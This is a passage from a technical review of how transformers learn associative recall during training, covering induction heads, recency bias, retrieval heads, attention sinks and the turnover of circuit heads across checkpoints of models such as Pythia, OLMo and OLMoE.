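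The time scale also makes these results hard to apply to recall. In the Pythia models, recall was largely in place after a few billion tokens, which would be only 1% or 2% of a run of 300 billion. Most of the tokens that the models learned to predict after that presumably required something other than the basic induction circuit. Comparing near and distant recall would require repeating the analysis on only the tokens that complete a repeated pair, with many checkpoints in the first few billion tokens of training.

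### Heads that favor recent tokens

If position encodings make nearby matches easier to find, attention heads should favor recent tokens. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) looked for this in GPT-2 models during training, using methods from research on human memory. People who study a list tend to remember its end (recency) and its beginning (primacy) best. After remembering one item, they are also likely to remember its neighbors next.

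The researchers trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text. At each checkpoint, they gave it 500 common tokens in random order, then the same sequence again. They recorded how much each token in the second copy attended to each token in the first, by position relative to its match. To measure recency, they fitted a straight line to the induction heads' attention scores, leaving out tokens within 50 positions of the match.

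| Update | Heads counted as induction heads | Average induction score | Recency slope per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| 3,000 | 19 | 0.0015 | 0.0032 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 |

The number of induction heads jumped between updates 500 and 1,000, and a preference for recent tokens became noticeable over the same period. That preference roughly doubled by update 3,000. If the slopes refer to scores before the softmax, as the large negative values in the plots suggest, a token 400 positions closer would get about 1.8 times as much attention at update 1,000 and about 3.6 times as much at update 3,000. So the heads' preference for recent tokens grew over these updates, rather than starting strong and fading.

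Most heads in the trained model showed recency, primacy, a preference for the match's neighbors, or some combination of these. Recency was common in both early and later layers, while primacy was common in the early layers and the preference for neighbors in the later ones. In most induction heads, the extra attention to the tokens after the match faded within about two to four tokens.

The preference for recent tokens seems to depend strongly on the position encodings. When Mistry and colleagues trained a model without them, the average recency slope of its induction heads was 0. When they doubled the size of the encodings, the slope rose to 0.0053. All these models predicted text about equally well, so the preference didn't noticeably affect their overall performance. A few other heads showed weak recency even without encodings, perhaps because each position can attend only to itself and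 earlier positions, which gives some information about order.

The induction heads in this experiment were weak, though. Uniform attention would give an average induction score of about 0.0007, and the trained heads reached only 0.0024. The method counts a head as an induction head if, among the 21 positions closest to the match, the head attends most to the token just after the match. About seven of the 144 heads would qualify by chance, and four did before training. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text had much stronger heads, with an average score of 0.05, but its attention didn't change linearly with position, so the researchers didn't calculate a recency slope.

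The design also can't show whether nearby pairings are recalled first, because every match is exactly 500 tokens back. The recency slope describes how a head treats other tokens at different distances, so it doesn't show whether the head can find a match at those distances.

Attention heads can prefer recent context without affecting the model's answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts with twelve worked examples. In the heads that read the examples, the attention score for the last example was 0.5 to 0.85 higher than for the first, which makes the attention about 1.6 to 2.3 times as strong. Other heads cancelled this preference, and shuffling the examples made no difference on average, although it changed the result considerably for individual prompts. Some heads could therefore prefer recent tokens early in training without delaying the model's ability to recall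 distant ones.

### Importance can look like nearness

A model may learn to use nearby tokens first because they are usually the most informative, not because they are near. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* uses an artificial task in which the two can be separated. Each token depends on the 12 tokens before it, in three groups of four:

$$x_t \sim \operatorname{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \tfrac{1}{4}\,x_{t-i}\right)$$

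$I(k)$ is the set of positions in group $k$, and the matrix $A_k$ determines how the tokens in that group affect the next token. The larger the matrix, the stronger the group's effect. In the main experiment, the nearest four tokens had the largest matrix and the most distant four had the smallest.

The model learned the groups in order from nearest to farthest. At update 60, all three heads attended mostly to the nearest group. By update 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by update 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The model's predictions first came close to those of a model limited to the previous four tokens, then eight, then 12.

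This looks as if the model learns nearby context first, but the researchers had made the nearest tokens the most important. When they made all three groups equally important, the model learned one group first and then the other two together. Chance differences between the heads determined which group came first. The stages also appeared when the researchers reversed the order of importance. In line with these results, the theory explains the order by how much each group contributes to the prediction, and distance has no separate role.

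With fewer training sequences, the models went through fewer stages and relied mainly on the more important positions. A model may therefore fail to learn a rare long-range dependency even when it has the capacity to.

In ordinary text, the preceding few words are usually more useful for predicting the next one than words hundreds of tokens back, so this theory fits the results on dependency length well. It is less relevant to recall, because the heads in the theory's task learn to attend to fixed positions, and each group needs its own attention pattern. A single induction head could cover every distance because it attends by content, so most of what it learns in recalling a nearby pairing would also work for a distant one.

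The theory might still apply to the previous-token head, which attends to a fixed position, one token back. That position is the same however far the cue is from the pairing, so the time needed to learn it wouldn't make the model learn to recall nearby pairings before distant ones.

### Why finished models recall the middle poorly

Trained models often do worst with material in the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as "lost in the middle". If distance were the main obstacle, they should do worst with material at the start. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with random sequences in four transformers and three recurrent or state-space models, which have a fixed-size memory. When a short part of an earlier episode was repeated as a cue, the models were reliably worst at recalling episodes from the middle of the prompt. Whether they did better with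 the beginning or the end varied by model.

To find out what causes this, Salvatore and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters from scratch, and gave them lists of 64 items. In one task, the models had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, they had to give only the last one to seven items. The last item was therefore part of every answer, while the seventh from the end was needed only when the model had to give all seven.

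Models trained to repeat whole lists did so almost perfectly, usually starting from the beginning. Models trained to recall the last few items were better at recalling those closest to the end. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, they recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but started its answers from either the beginning or the end of the list.

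Another task was much closer to associative recall. The models read a list of 64 symbols and then a short run of symbols from it, and had to supply the symbols that came next. This cue could come from anywhere in the list, so the recall distance varied while the list length stayed the same. When all parts of the list were equally likely to be tested, all three models approached ceiling performance. When half the questions favored the end of the list, the GPT-2 models became clearly worse at recalling the middle, and the Llama model became slightly worse.

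These results suggest that a transformer can learn to recall equally well at different distances if its training data rewards this. They also suggest that extra training on recent items can make recall from the middle worse. The combined training paired each question that favored the end with one drawn from the whole list, so the model still trained regularly on the middle. A smaller model may devote its limited capacity to the part of the list that matters most, which would explain why the Llama model had less trouble.

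Extra practice explains why models recall the end of the list better, but not why they also recall the beginning better. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the advantage of the beginning partly to attention sinks. When they disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, the models became worse at repeating whole lists, especially the first item, but not significantly worse at giving the last few items. This may have removed more than the sinks, but when they disrupted attention to other positions as a control, recall got worse only near those positions. Sinks therefore probably help models recall early material, and they might also have helped Daniels and colleagues' model recall its most distant needles.

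There is also evidence that recall can work at distances a model never saw in training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained small models on inputs of 96 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 768. Recall went from 32% to 26% in one of the two models with softmax attention and from 28% to 32% in the other. Recall was low in both models but stayed above the study's threshold for retrieval, which is roughly what one would expect if the models search by content.

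*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) also found little overall preference for recent tokens. Language models from four families read 500 tokens in random order, followed by a repeat of the one at position 250. Several of the models gave a much higher probability to the token that had followed it the first time. The other tokens had nearly equal probabilities across the list, with a slight rise towards the end in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. This test also fixed the recall distance, so it shows how the models treat the rest of the list but doesn't measure how well they recall a pairing from different distances.

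All of these studies examined fully trained models, so they don't show which distances the models learned first. A model that recalls equally well at every distance could have learned the short distances first, and one that recalls poorly from the middle of its context could have recalled equally well from every position earlier in training.

### The missing test

In ordinary language modeling, models probably learn to use nearby context before distant context, mainly because nearby context is more informative and easier to use. For associative recall, this order is still a reasonable guess, because position encodings and training text both favor short distances. However, the best evidence from training shows no such order when the model has to use the label.

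A better test would be to train a small transformer on random pairings separated by filler and, from the start of training, measure recall at each distance. The filler should contain no other pairings, so that changing the distance doesn't add competing pairs. Researchers could then vary the number of competing pairs while keeping the input length fixed.

A separate control for absolute position is to add filler before the pairing, which moves both the pairing and the cue away from the start without changing the distance between them. If the filler doesn't change when recall emerges, any effect of moving the pairing alone is probably due to distance. Otherwise, the test would have to cover many combinations of pairing and cue positions.

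The training data should include every distance equally often in one set of runs, mostly short distances in another and mostly long distances in a third. The two expectations then lead to different results:

- **Matching by content alone:** recall emerges at about the same time at every distance, in all three sets of runs.
- **Position encodings:** short distances come first even when all distances are equally common, and the delay shrinks or disappears in models without position encodings.
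- **Text statistics:** the most common distances come first, so the order reverses when most pairings are far from their cues.

The experiment should use a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the right token, with checkpoints saved every few dozen updates around the jump. Repeating the training run with several random seeds would show whether a small lag is consistent. The same measurements on a language model trained on ordinary text would show whether the result carries over. Recall across tens of thousands of tokens would need a separate test, since most models first train on much shorter sequences.

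*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) may have the closest published design. It studies hybrid models, which alternate layers of ordinary attention with layers limited to nearby text or a compressed memory. The small models were trained on short- and long-range recall equally often, along with two related tasks. The main results track the parts of the recall circuit during training, not when recall begins at each distance.

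They also trained larger hybrids on web text, setting the starting weights so that some heads were biased towards the previous token. In a 79-million-parameter model, this made short-range recall worse and long-range recall better in all three random seeds. In a 318-million-parameter model, short-range recall again worsened in all three, but the effect on long-range recall was mixed.

Short-range and long-range recall therefore don't always improve together, at least in hybrids. A hybrid can answer some questions about nearby text from its compressed memory, without the induction circuit, so short-range recall might appear first simply because it has a second route. In an ordinary transformer, both kinds of recall may depend much more on the same heads. Cheng and colleagues also found that models with a compressed memory could recall well even when the previous-token step was weak, so an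 experiment on hybrids would have to measure which route the model uses at each distance.

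## When do the heads that retrieve from long documents form?

Most of the heads that retrieve facts from long documents seem to form while a model still trains on short sequences. Later training on long sequences strengthens these heads and adds a few more. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports that the number of these heads in OLMo-2 7B more than tripled after about 2 trillion tokens. Recall over short distances usually appears much earlier, within the first few billion tokens. But the model already had about 100 of the long-document heads at the first checkpoint tested, so retrieval probably began before the late increase.

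### Finding retrieval heads

The term comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They gave models needle-in-a-haystack tests and recorded where each head attended as the model wrote its answer. A head copies a token if its highest attention falls on a token in the needle (the hidden sentence) and the model is writing that same token at that moment. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

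$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues scored each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted heads that averaged more than 0.1. A head that sometimes copies part of a needle can still miss this threshold. For example, if it copies 3 of 10 tokens in one test and none in three others, it averages 0.075.

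Only 3–6% of heads passed in the models they studied, which came from four families. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything.

Masking experiments showed that the models need these heads. When Wu and colleagues masked, or switched off, the 50 heads with the highest scores (about 5% of the total), every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. With the top heads masked, the models still wrote fluent answers, but these left out parts of the needle or were made up. The heads also matter outside this artificial test, since masking them lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%.

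Retrieval heads and induction heads are defined differently, but one head could meet both definitions. To produce the first token of an answer, a retrieval head may have to find the needle from a question with different wording, which an induction head's token matching can't always do. Later tokens are easier. If the needle contains "eat a sandwich" and the model has just written "eat", an induction head will find the earlier "eat" and attend to "a", the next token the model writes. That counts as copying, so an ordinary induction head can earn a high retrieval score once the answer is under way. Scoring the first token separately would help distinguish the two kinds of head.

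*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score also misses heads that find a relevant passage but don't copy it word for word. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the heads doing the retrieval change from one generated token to the next, which an average doesn't show. Wu and colleagues had seen milder variation in a long-context version of Llama-2 7B, where 12 heads copied at least part of the needle in every context tested, while weaker heads did so only in some.

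### Before any training on long sequences

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually pretrain a model on short ones and then continue pretraining on long ones. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after this second stage. Across all heads, retrieval scores in the original model and its long-context version had a correlation above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 between models from different families. They concluded that the long-context version uses the same retrieval heads as the original.

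In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training their own models from scratch. They trained nine models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. The models differed in head width (the number of entries in each query and key vector), with three runs per width. For each width, the table shows the total number of retrieval heads across the three runs and the average score on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, mostly needle tests.

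| Head width | Retrieval heads before long training | After | Kept | RULER before | RULER before, with sharpened attention | RULER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12 | 21 | 12 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 17.8 | 29.6 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Of the 52 retrieval heads present before training on long sequences, 51 were still retrieval heads afterwards, and 14 other heads had become retrieval heads. At least in these models, most retrieval heads form within the first 100 billion tokens of training, on sequences of only 4,096 tokens.

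There is a catch in how Tokui and colleagues found the early heads. Attention spreads out over long texts, so they sharpened it by multiplying each query at position $p$ by

$$\frac{\log(4000+p)}{\log 4000}$$

This factor is 1 at the start of the text and about 1.5 at position 262,144. The heads therefore attended preferentially to the needle before long training, but the models may not have been able to use this attention well at long distances.

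Sharpening attention without any training produced 82% of the eventual improvement on RULER in the models with the narrowest heads and 45% in those with the widest. So long-sequence training probably helps partly by teaching the models to concentrate attention more strongly. The heads' own weights hardly need to change for this. When Tokui and colleagues froze the main attention weights during the long-sequence stage, the models ended up with 62 retrieval heads in total instead of 65.

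The same pattern appears in a much larger model. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining. At each checkpoint they ranked the model's 1,024 heads by retrieval score and compared the top 30 with the previous checkpoint's top 30.

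| Tokens of continued pretraining | Top 30 heads in common | Rank correlation across all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | .73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | .92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | .92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | .88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | .89 |

Two random sets of 30 heads would have about one in common, so even the first overlap is far above chance. The larger change in the first 20 billion tokens may have occurred because the model had to adapt to a new position encoding at the start of this stage. After that, the overlap never fell below 93%.

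These figures compare neighboring checkpoints, so small changes could add up, and in the worst case only 17 of the original 30 heads would remain at the end. The starting model was also already able to handle 32,000 tokens, and this stage only doubled that. Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, but their data can't show what happened when the model was first trained on long sequences. Tokui and colleagues provide better evidence for that step.

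The existing heads' scores and the number of heads above the threshold both rose during the 200 billion tokens. Both tended to be higher at checkpoints that did better on long-context tasks after fine-tuning. But there were only six checkpoints, and most of the measures improved over time, so this correlation is weak evidence of causation.

### The late rise in OLMo-2

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, taken between 84 billion and 3,859 billion training tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold and mostly stayed between 300 and 449. The checkpoints are about 84 billion tokens apart, so a rise that looks abrupt could still have taken tens of billions of tokens.

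Bayram describes retrieval heads as forming late in pretraining, but 100 were already present at the first checkpoint. These heads must have attended to the needle selectively. The needle was a short sentence, "The secret passphrase is", followed by five random characters. In a text of 1,000 tokens or more, a head with random attention would pick a token in that sentence only about 1% of the time, far below the threshold of 10%. The presence of these early heads is compatible with the results from Tokui and colleagues, so the conflict is only about why the count later grew so much.

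Bayram found only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished model, which makes the rise harder to interpret. That is less than a third of the count at the plateau, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The finished model had gone through a further stage of training, which might have changed its attention, or the two sets of tests might have differed in some way that affected the count.

Yet the finished model retrieved the passphrase perfectly from texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Masking 87 retrieval heads reduced its accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. A model can therefore retrieve perfectly at this length with fewer heads above the threshold than OLMo-2 had before the rise, so this kind of recall doesn't seem to need the additional 200 to 350 heads.

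The threshold could account for much of the jump. A head counts if its attention peaks on the needle in more than 10 of every 100 tests. If 250 heads each went from 8 tests to 12, the count would rise by 250, although no single head had changed much. This is plausible in OLMo-2 because most of its heads have some retrieval signal, whereas 86% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B score exactly zero. A count that depends on many borderline heads could also fall suddenly, and at step 700,000 the count dropped to 112 before recovering. Bayram varied the threshold for the finished models but not for the curve over training.

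Thresholds also differ between studies. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) used 0.1 for Llama-3.1 but 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3. Plotting the average score, or the counts at several thresholds, would show whether OLMo-2 gained new retrieval heads or many weak ones became slightly stronger.

Bayram's detector is looser than the original one. It considers only where each head attends just before the answer and doesn't require the head to attend to the token the model is about to write. A head that looks for repeated words could qualify, because the question and the needle share the words "secret passphrase". In the finished OLMo-2, a stricter copying score picked out a substantially different set of heads, and the two sets shared less than half of their combined members. At the plateau, 29–44% of all heads counted as retrieval heads, compared with 3–6% in the models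 that Wu and colleagues studied, so the looser test may have included many heads that don't copy.

**The length of the test texts** is a less likely explanation for the jump, since Bayram tested every checkpoint in the same way, but it could affect what the jump means. The main tests used texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and the count combines their results. If the scores rose only on the longest texts, that would be evidence that the heads had begun to work over greater distances.

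Heads found in short texts seem to matter in long ones, though. Ma and Okazaki identified retrieval heads with texts of up to 5,000 tokens, then trained Llama-3.1 8B to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with these heads masked. Its average score on tasks with 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.2 when the training used answers given with the same number of other heads masked. For Qwen3 at this length, masking random heads worked slightly better, so the effect isn't equally clear in every model.

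**Changes in the data or the learning rate** are also possible causes, since they can affect retrieval late in training. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that after training on longer sequences, the model found a needle at almost all positions in texts of up to 34,000 tokens, and at all of them after annealing, a final stage of training. But the number of retrieval heads in Hunyuan-A13B also grew while the learning rate was constant, so growth doesn't require a change in the learning rate. An easy first check would be to compare the timing of OLMo-2's rise with its training schedule.

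All of this comes from a single training run of OLMo-2, and in a second run the rise might happen at another time or not at all. The nine small models that Tokui and colleagues trained had between 3 and 9 retrieval heads before long training, and the count varied even among models of the same design.

Bayram didn't measure recall at each checkpoint, so the late rise shows that more heads attended to the needle, but not that the model had become better at retrieving it. Testing accuracy at several text lengths just before and after 2,014 billion tokens would show whether it had. These tests would only cover distances up to about 8,000 tokens, and even a clear improvement wouldn't show whether the model had learned to recall nearby pairings before distant ones.

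### How soon long training helps

Once a model starts training on long sequences, retrieval can improve quickly. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B saved while its developers extended its context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The model had to find facts about one person in a context filled with fictional biographies. Accuracy was highest at the 4,000-step checkpoint, then fell slightly and stayed level through the last checkpoint at 20,000 steps.

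Accuracy at reasoning over the same kind of text hardly improved, staying around 10%. The model also got worse at citing the right biography and at declining to answer when the fact was missing. Yang and colleagues suggest the early gain came from the model adapting to position encodings it hadn't seen before. This fits the evidence that the retrieval heads already exist and need only small adjustments.

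One of the reasoning tasks, calculating the age difference between two people, improved along with retrieval, so the contrast between retrieval and reasoning is a little less sharp than it sounds. Yang and colleagues moved the task to the retrieval group because the model could already do the arithmetic and mainly had trouble finding the ages. That is sensible, but it means that long training can help with reasoning tasks when retrieval is the obstacle.

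Other models kept improving for much longer. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000, and its RULER score was still rising at the end. They also found that scores can fluctuate considerably between checkpoints when the learning rate is constant, so they averaged the last four checkpoints. The exact position of Qwen2.5's peak may therefore mean little, though the early gain was large enough to be real.

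The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Hunyuan-A13B came close to a perfect score on the needle test after 20 billion tokens, but the probability it gave to the right answer kept increasing until about 150 billion. An easy test can miss this later improvement, because once a model ranks the right token first, raising that token's probability from 60% to 95% doesn't change the answer.

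A harder test can instead make retrieval seem to form late. In *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026), models with 530 million parameters scored near zero on the usual needle test after 50 billion tokens, though Pythia models of similar size could recall repeated word lists after a few billion. The researchers had to switch to a simpler test that only required the model to pick out a single hidden digit.

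The usual test is harder partly because of distance and partly because of how the needle is worded. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) compared the standard needle with one that included both the question and the answer. Ordinary transformers retrieved the needle containing the question perfectly anywhere within their training length, but they sometimes failed with the standard one. Repeating the question gives the model an exact match to search for, as in simple associative recall.

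Long training also makes models less sensitive to extra text in the context. Liang and colleagues kept the distance between the needle and the question fixed and added more text before the needle. At the start of continued pretraining, Hunyuan-A13B became less certain of the answer as this text got longer. By the later checkpoints, the added text made little difference. Some of the apparent improvement in recall over longer distances may therefore come from learning to ignore more irrelevant text.

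## Does the recall circuit stay the same after it forms?

The recall circuit often changes after it forms. A language model that can recall usually keeps the ability, as Pythia did with repeated nouns, but the heads responsible can change. Retrieval heads mostly kept their role during training on long sequences. Induction heads were less stable in two of the three models that Xu followed, where three of the first five had lost the role by the end of training. Small models trained on artificial data can lose recall itself, though under conditions that ordinary language-model training doesn't seem to meet.

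### Most of the final heads, but a different set

Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at checkpoints throughout training, nominally ten per model but only eight for OLMoE. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity, the ratio of its attention on the right token to its average attention on other positions, was at least 50. In Xu's 256-token test sequences, a head at that threshold puts a little under a fifth of its attention on the right token.

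By this measure, about two-thirds of the final induction heads were in place after 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE, or between 0.3% and 2% of each training run. Yet the first and final sets of induction heads had Jaccard similarities of only 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29, respectively. Jaccard similarity is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

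Pythia 1B shows how both results can be true. Five heads passed the threshold at 6 billion tokens, and three passed at the end, including two of the original five. The early checkpoint therefore had two of the three final heads, or 67%. But of the six heads that passed at either point, only two passed at both, or 33%. The second figure is lower because it also counts the three early heads that no longer passed at the end.

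Xu's percentages imply these counts for the three models:

| Model | First set | Final set | In both | Dropped out | Joined | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 |

With so few heads, one head near the threshold can change the overlap a lot. One of Pythia's early heads fell from a selectivity of 164 to about 50, so it was still fairly selective when it fell below the threshold. But OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, so their role did change. The overlap also stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

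At least one of the OLMo heads that passed at 23 billion tokens must have dropped out later. At least three heads passed at that point, but the three final heads didn't all pass together until the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion. Xu describes the heads as joining without any dropping out, which seems to be true only of the first set.

Xu also looked for an earlier sign that a head was specializing. The participation ratio measures how many directions a head's output covers across the test sequences. If $p_i$ is the share of the output's squared size along direction $i$, the ratio is

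$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

so a head that always outputs much the same vector scores about 1, and one that uses 27 directions equally scores 27. In Pythia's strongest final induction head, the ratio jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while its selectivity was still below 4 at 1.07 billion. All ten final induction heads in the three models had a raised ratio by the time they passed the threshold. But the ratio also rose in heads that later dropped out, so it can't show which heads will last.

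### What happens to the heads that drop out?

A head that no longer looks like an induction head might still help the model recall. To test this, Xu removed heads and compared the change in accuracy with the change from removing random heads in the same layers.

Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, whose attention stays on the first token. The others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of to the token after that occurrence.

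| Heads removed | Change in accuracy when the first set formed (points) | Change at the end of training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: dropped out, all now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: dropped out, mixed roles | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these, now a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: another, now a sink | not reported | −0.3 |
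| OLMoE: joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: a duplicate-token head throughout | not reported | −3.2 |

The duplicate-token head still mattered, but the heads that became sinks no longer did. This makes sense if the model recalls by the second route found in GPT-2, which starts by finding the cue's last occurrence. The duplicate-token head would then have moved to another step of the circuit, and a test that measures only attention to the final answer would miss it.

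*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) supports this caution about attention patterns. In checkpoints of the same three models, neither selectivity nor the participation ratio reliably tracked what heads contributed, as measured by ablation.

The finished models got only about 4–5% of the answers right, so a loss of 3 or 4 points is most of their accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the heads that dropped out of the circuit lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing those that joined later lowered it by 4.3. Together these losses exceed the model's total accuracy of less than 5%, so the two groups probably depend on each other. Only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and Xu reports a separate ablation for just one of them. The link between a head's new role and its importance is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very few heads.

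### Attention sinks spread later

Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that attention sinks can hold this spare attention while contributing little information. Sinks didn't appear in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalization, where the weights need not sum to one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks also keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. It found that sinks form at the first token however developers pack texts into training sequences.

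Xu compared when three induction heads had formed with when sinks became common:

| Model | Three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks | Gap between first and last milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion | About 50× |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion | 11.5× |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion or earlier | 41 billion | 419 billion | At least 21× |

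Xu's main claim is that induction comes 10 to 20 times earlier, in tokens, than sinks in the two models labeled as trained on the web-text dataset DCLM. The two developments are clearly separate in OLMo, where sinks went from 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. In OLMoE, the size of the gap depends on the share of heads used as the milestone for sinks. Half of all heads is a demanding milestone, and sinks had already reached 10% at about twice the token count of the first checkpoint.

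The DCLM label also seems wrong for OLMo 1B. Its developers' *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists Dolma as the training dataset. This weakens Xu's conclusion that architecture explains why sinks spread abruptly in OLMo and gradually in OLMoE, since the training data differed too. It doesn't affect the measured gap.

Unlike induction heads, sinks never lost their role in any of the three models, and their number grew. None formed in the first two layers, and the earliest ones tended to appear around the middle of the network. The growth in sinks could explain why some induction heads disappear, but the timing alone doesn't show that sinks displace them. A head might equally become a sink because other heads have made its old role unnecessary.

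### Models whose heads stayed the same

Induction heads don't always change. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined a 124-million-parameter model whose training text switched from one collection of English web pages to another. The same five induction heads were present before the switch and at the end of training. But training after the switch lasted only about half a billion tokens, while the changes in Pythia and OLMoE happened over hundreds of billions or trillions. Chen and colleagues also found that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model kept copying throughout training, and they suggest that circuits may be more rigid in small models.

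Another experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggests how a model can keep an ability while the heads behind it change. A 51-million-parameter model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a story, mainly using four heads. At update 4,000, its accuracy was 84%. Removing any one of the four heads left accuracy at 60% or higher, but removing all four reduced it to 15%. With this redundancy, one head can weaken while the others compensate. These four heads didn't change roles, though, since removing them was about as damaging at update 10,000.

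The heads in other Pythia circuits also change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, Tigges and colleagues found a head that began copying names into answers after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the same types of head continued to work together in much the same way. Larger models tended to have more stable circuits.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model had a median accuracy of 97% by update 2,000 and 92% at the end. The set of three most important heads differed between these two points in every run. In Pythia 1B, two heads in the last layer initially carried the information, but a head two layers earlier had become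 the most important by update 18,000. Many of the relevant neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons stayed the same but began working through the new head. Turnover therefore isn't specific to recall or to Xu's threshold.

### Can recall itself disappear?

Recall from context can fade in small models if they have another way to get the answer. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer models on the bursty lists of labeled characters from the 2022 experiments of Chan, Santoro and colleagues. The model could either recall the last character's label from the list or memorize it, because each class kept the same label throughout training.

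To test recall alone, the researchers gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each list. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. They ran most experiments for 50 million updates. Recall had looked permanent in the 2022 experiments because those stopped at 500,000 updates, before it had peaked.

Several changes delayed or weakened the decline. It was slower with 12,800 classes than with 1,600, and slower in wider models, but depth had no consistent effect. A moderately Zipfian distribution of classes delayed the peak, while an extreme one stopped recall from emerging. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, was the most effective change. At suitable strengths, it seemed to prevent the decline for as long as the experiments lasted.

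### Strategies that compete and cooperate

Competition between recall and memorization would explain why recall fades, but makes it puzzling that recall develops at all. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the two strategies also help each other. They used a two-layer attention-only model, lists of two labeled characters and 12,800 classes.

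Suppose character X has label 24 during training and Y has label 25. A test list swaps the labels, and the model must then label another X. A model that recalls the pairing from the list answers 25. Midway through training, the model mostly did this, but by the end it answered 24, X's training label.

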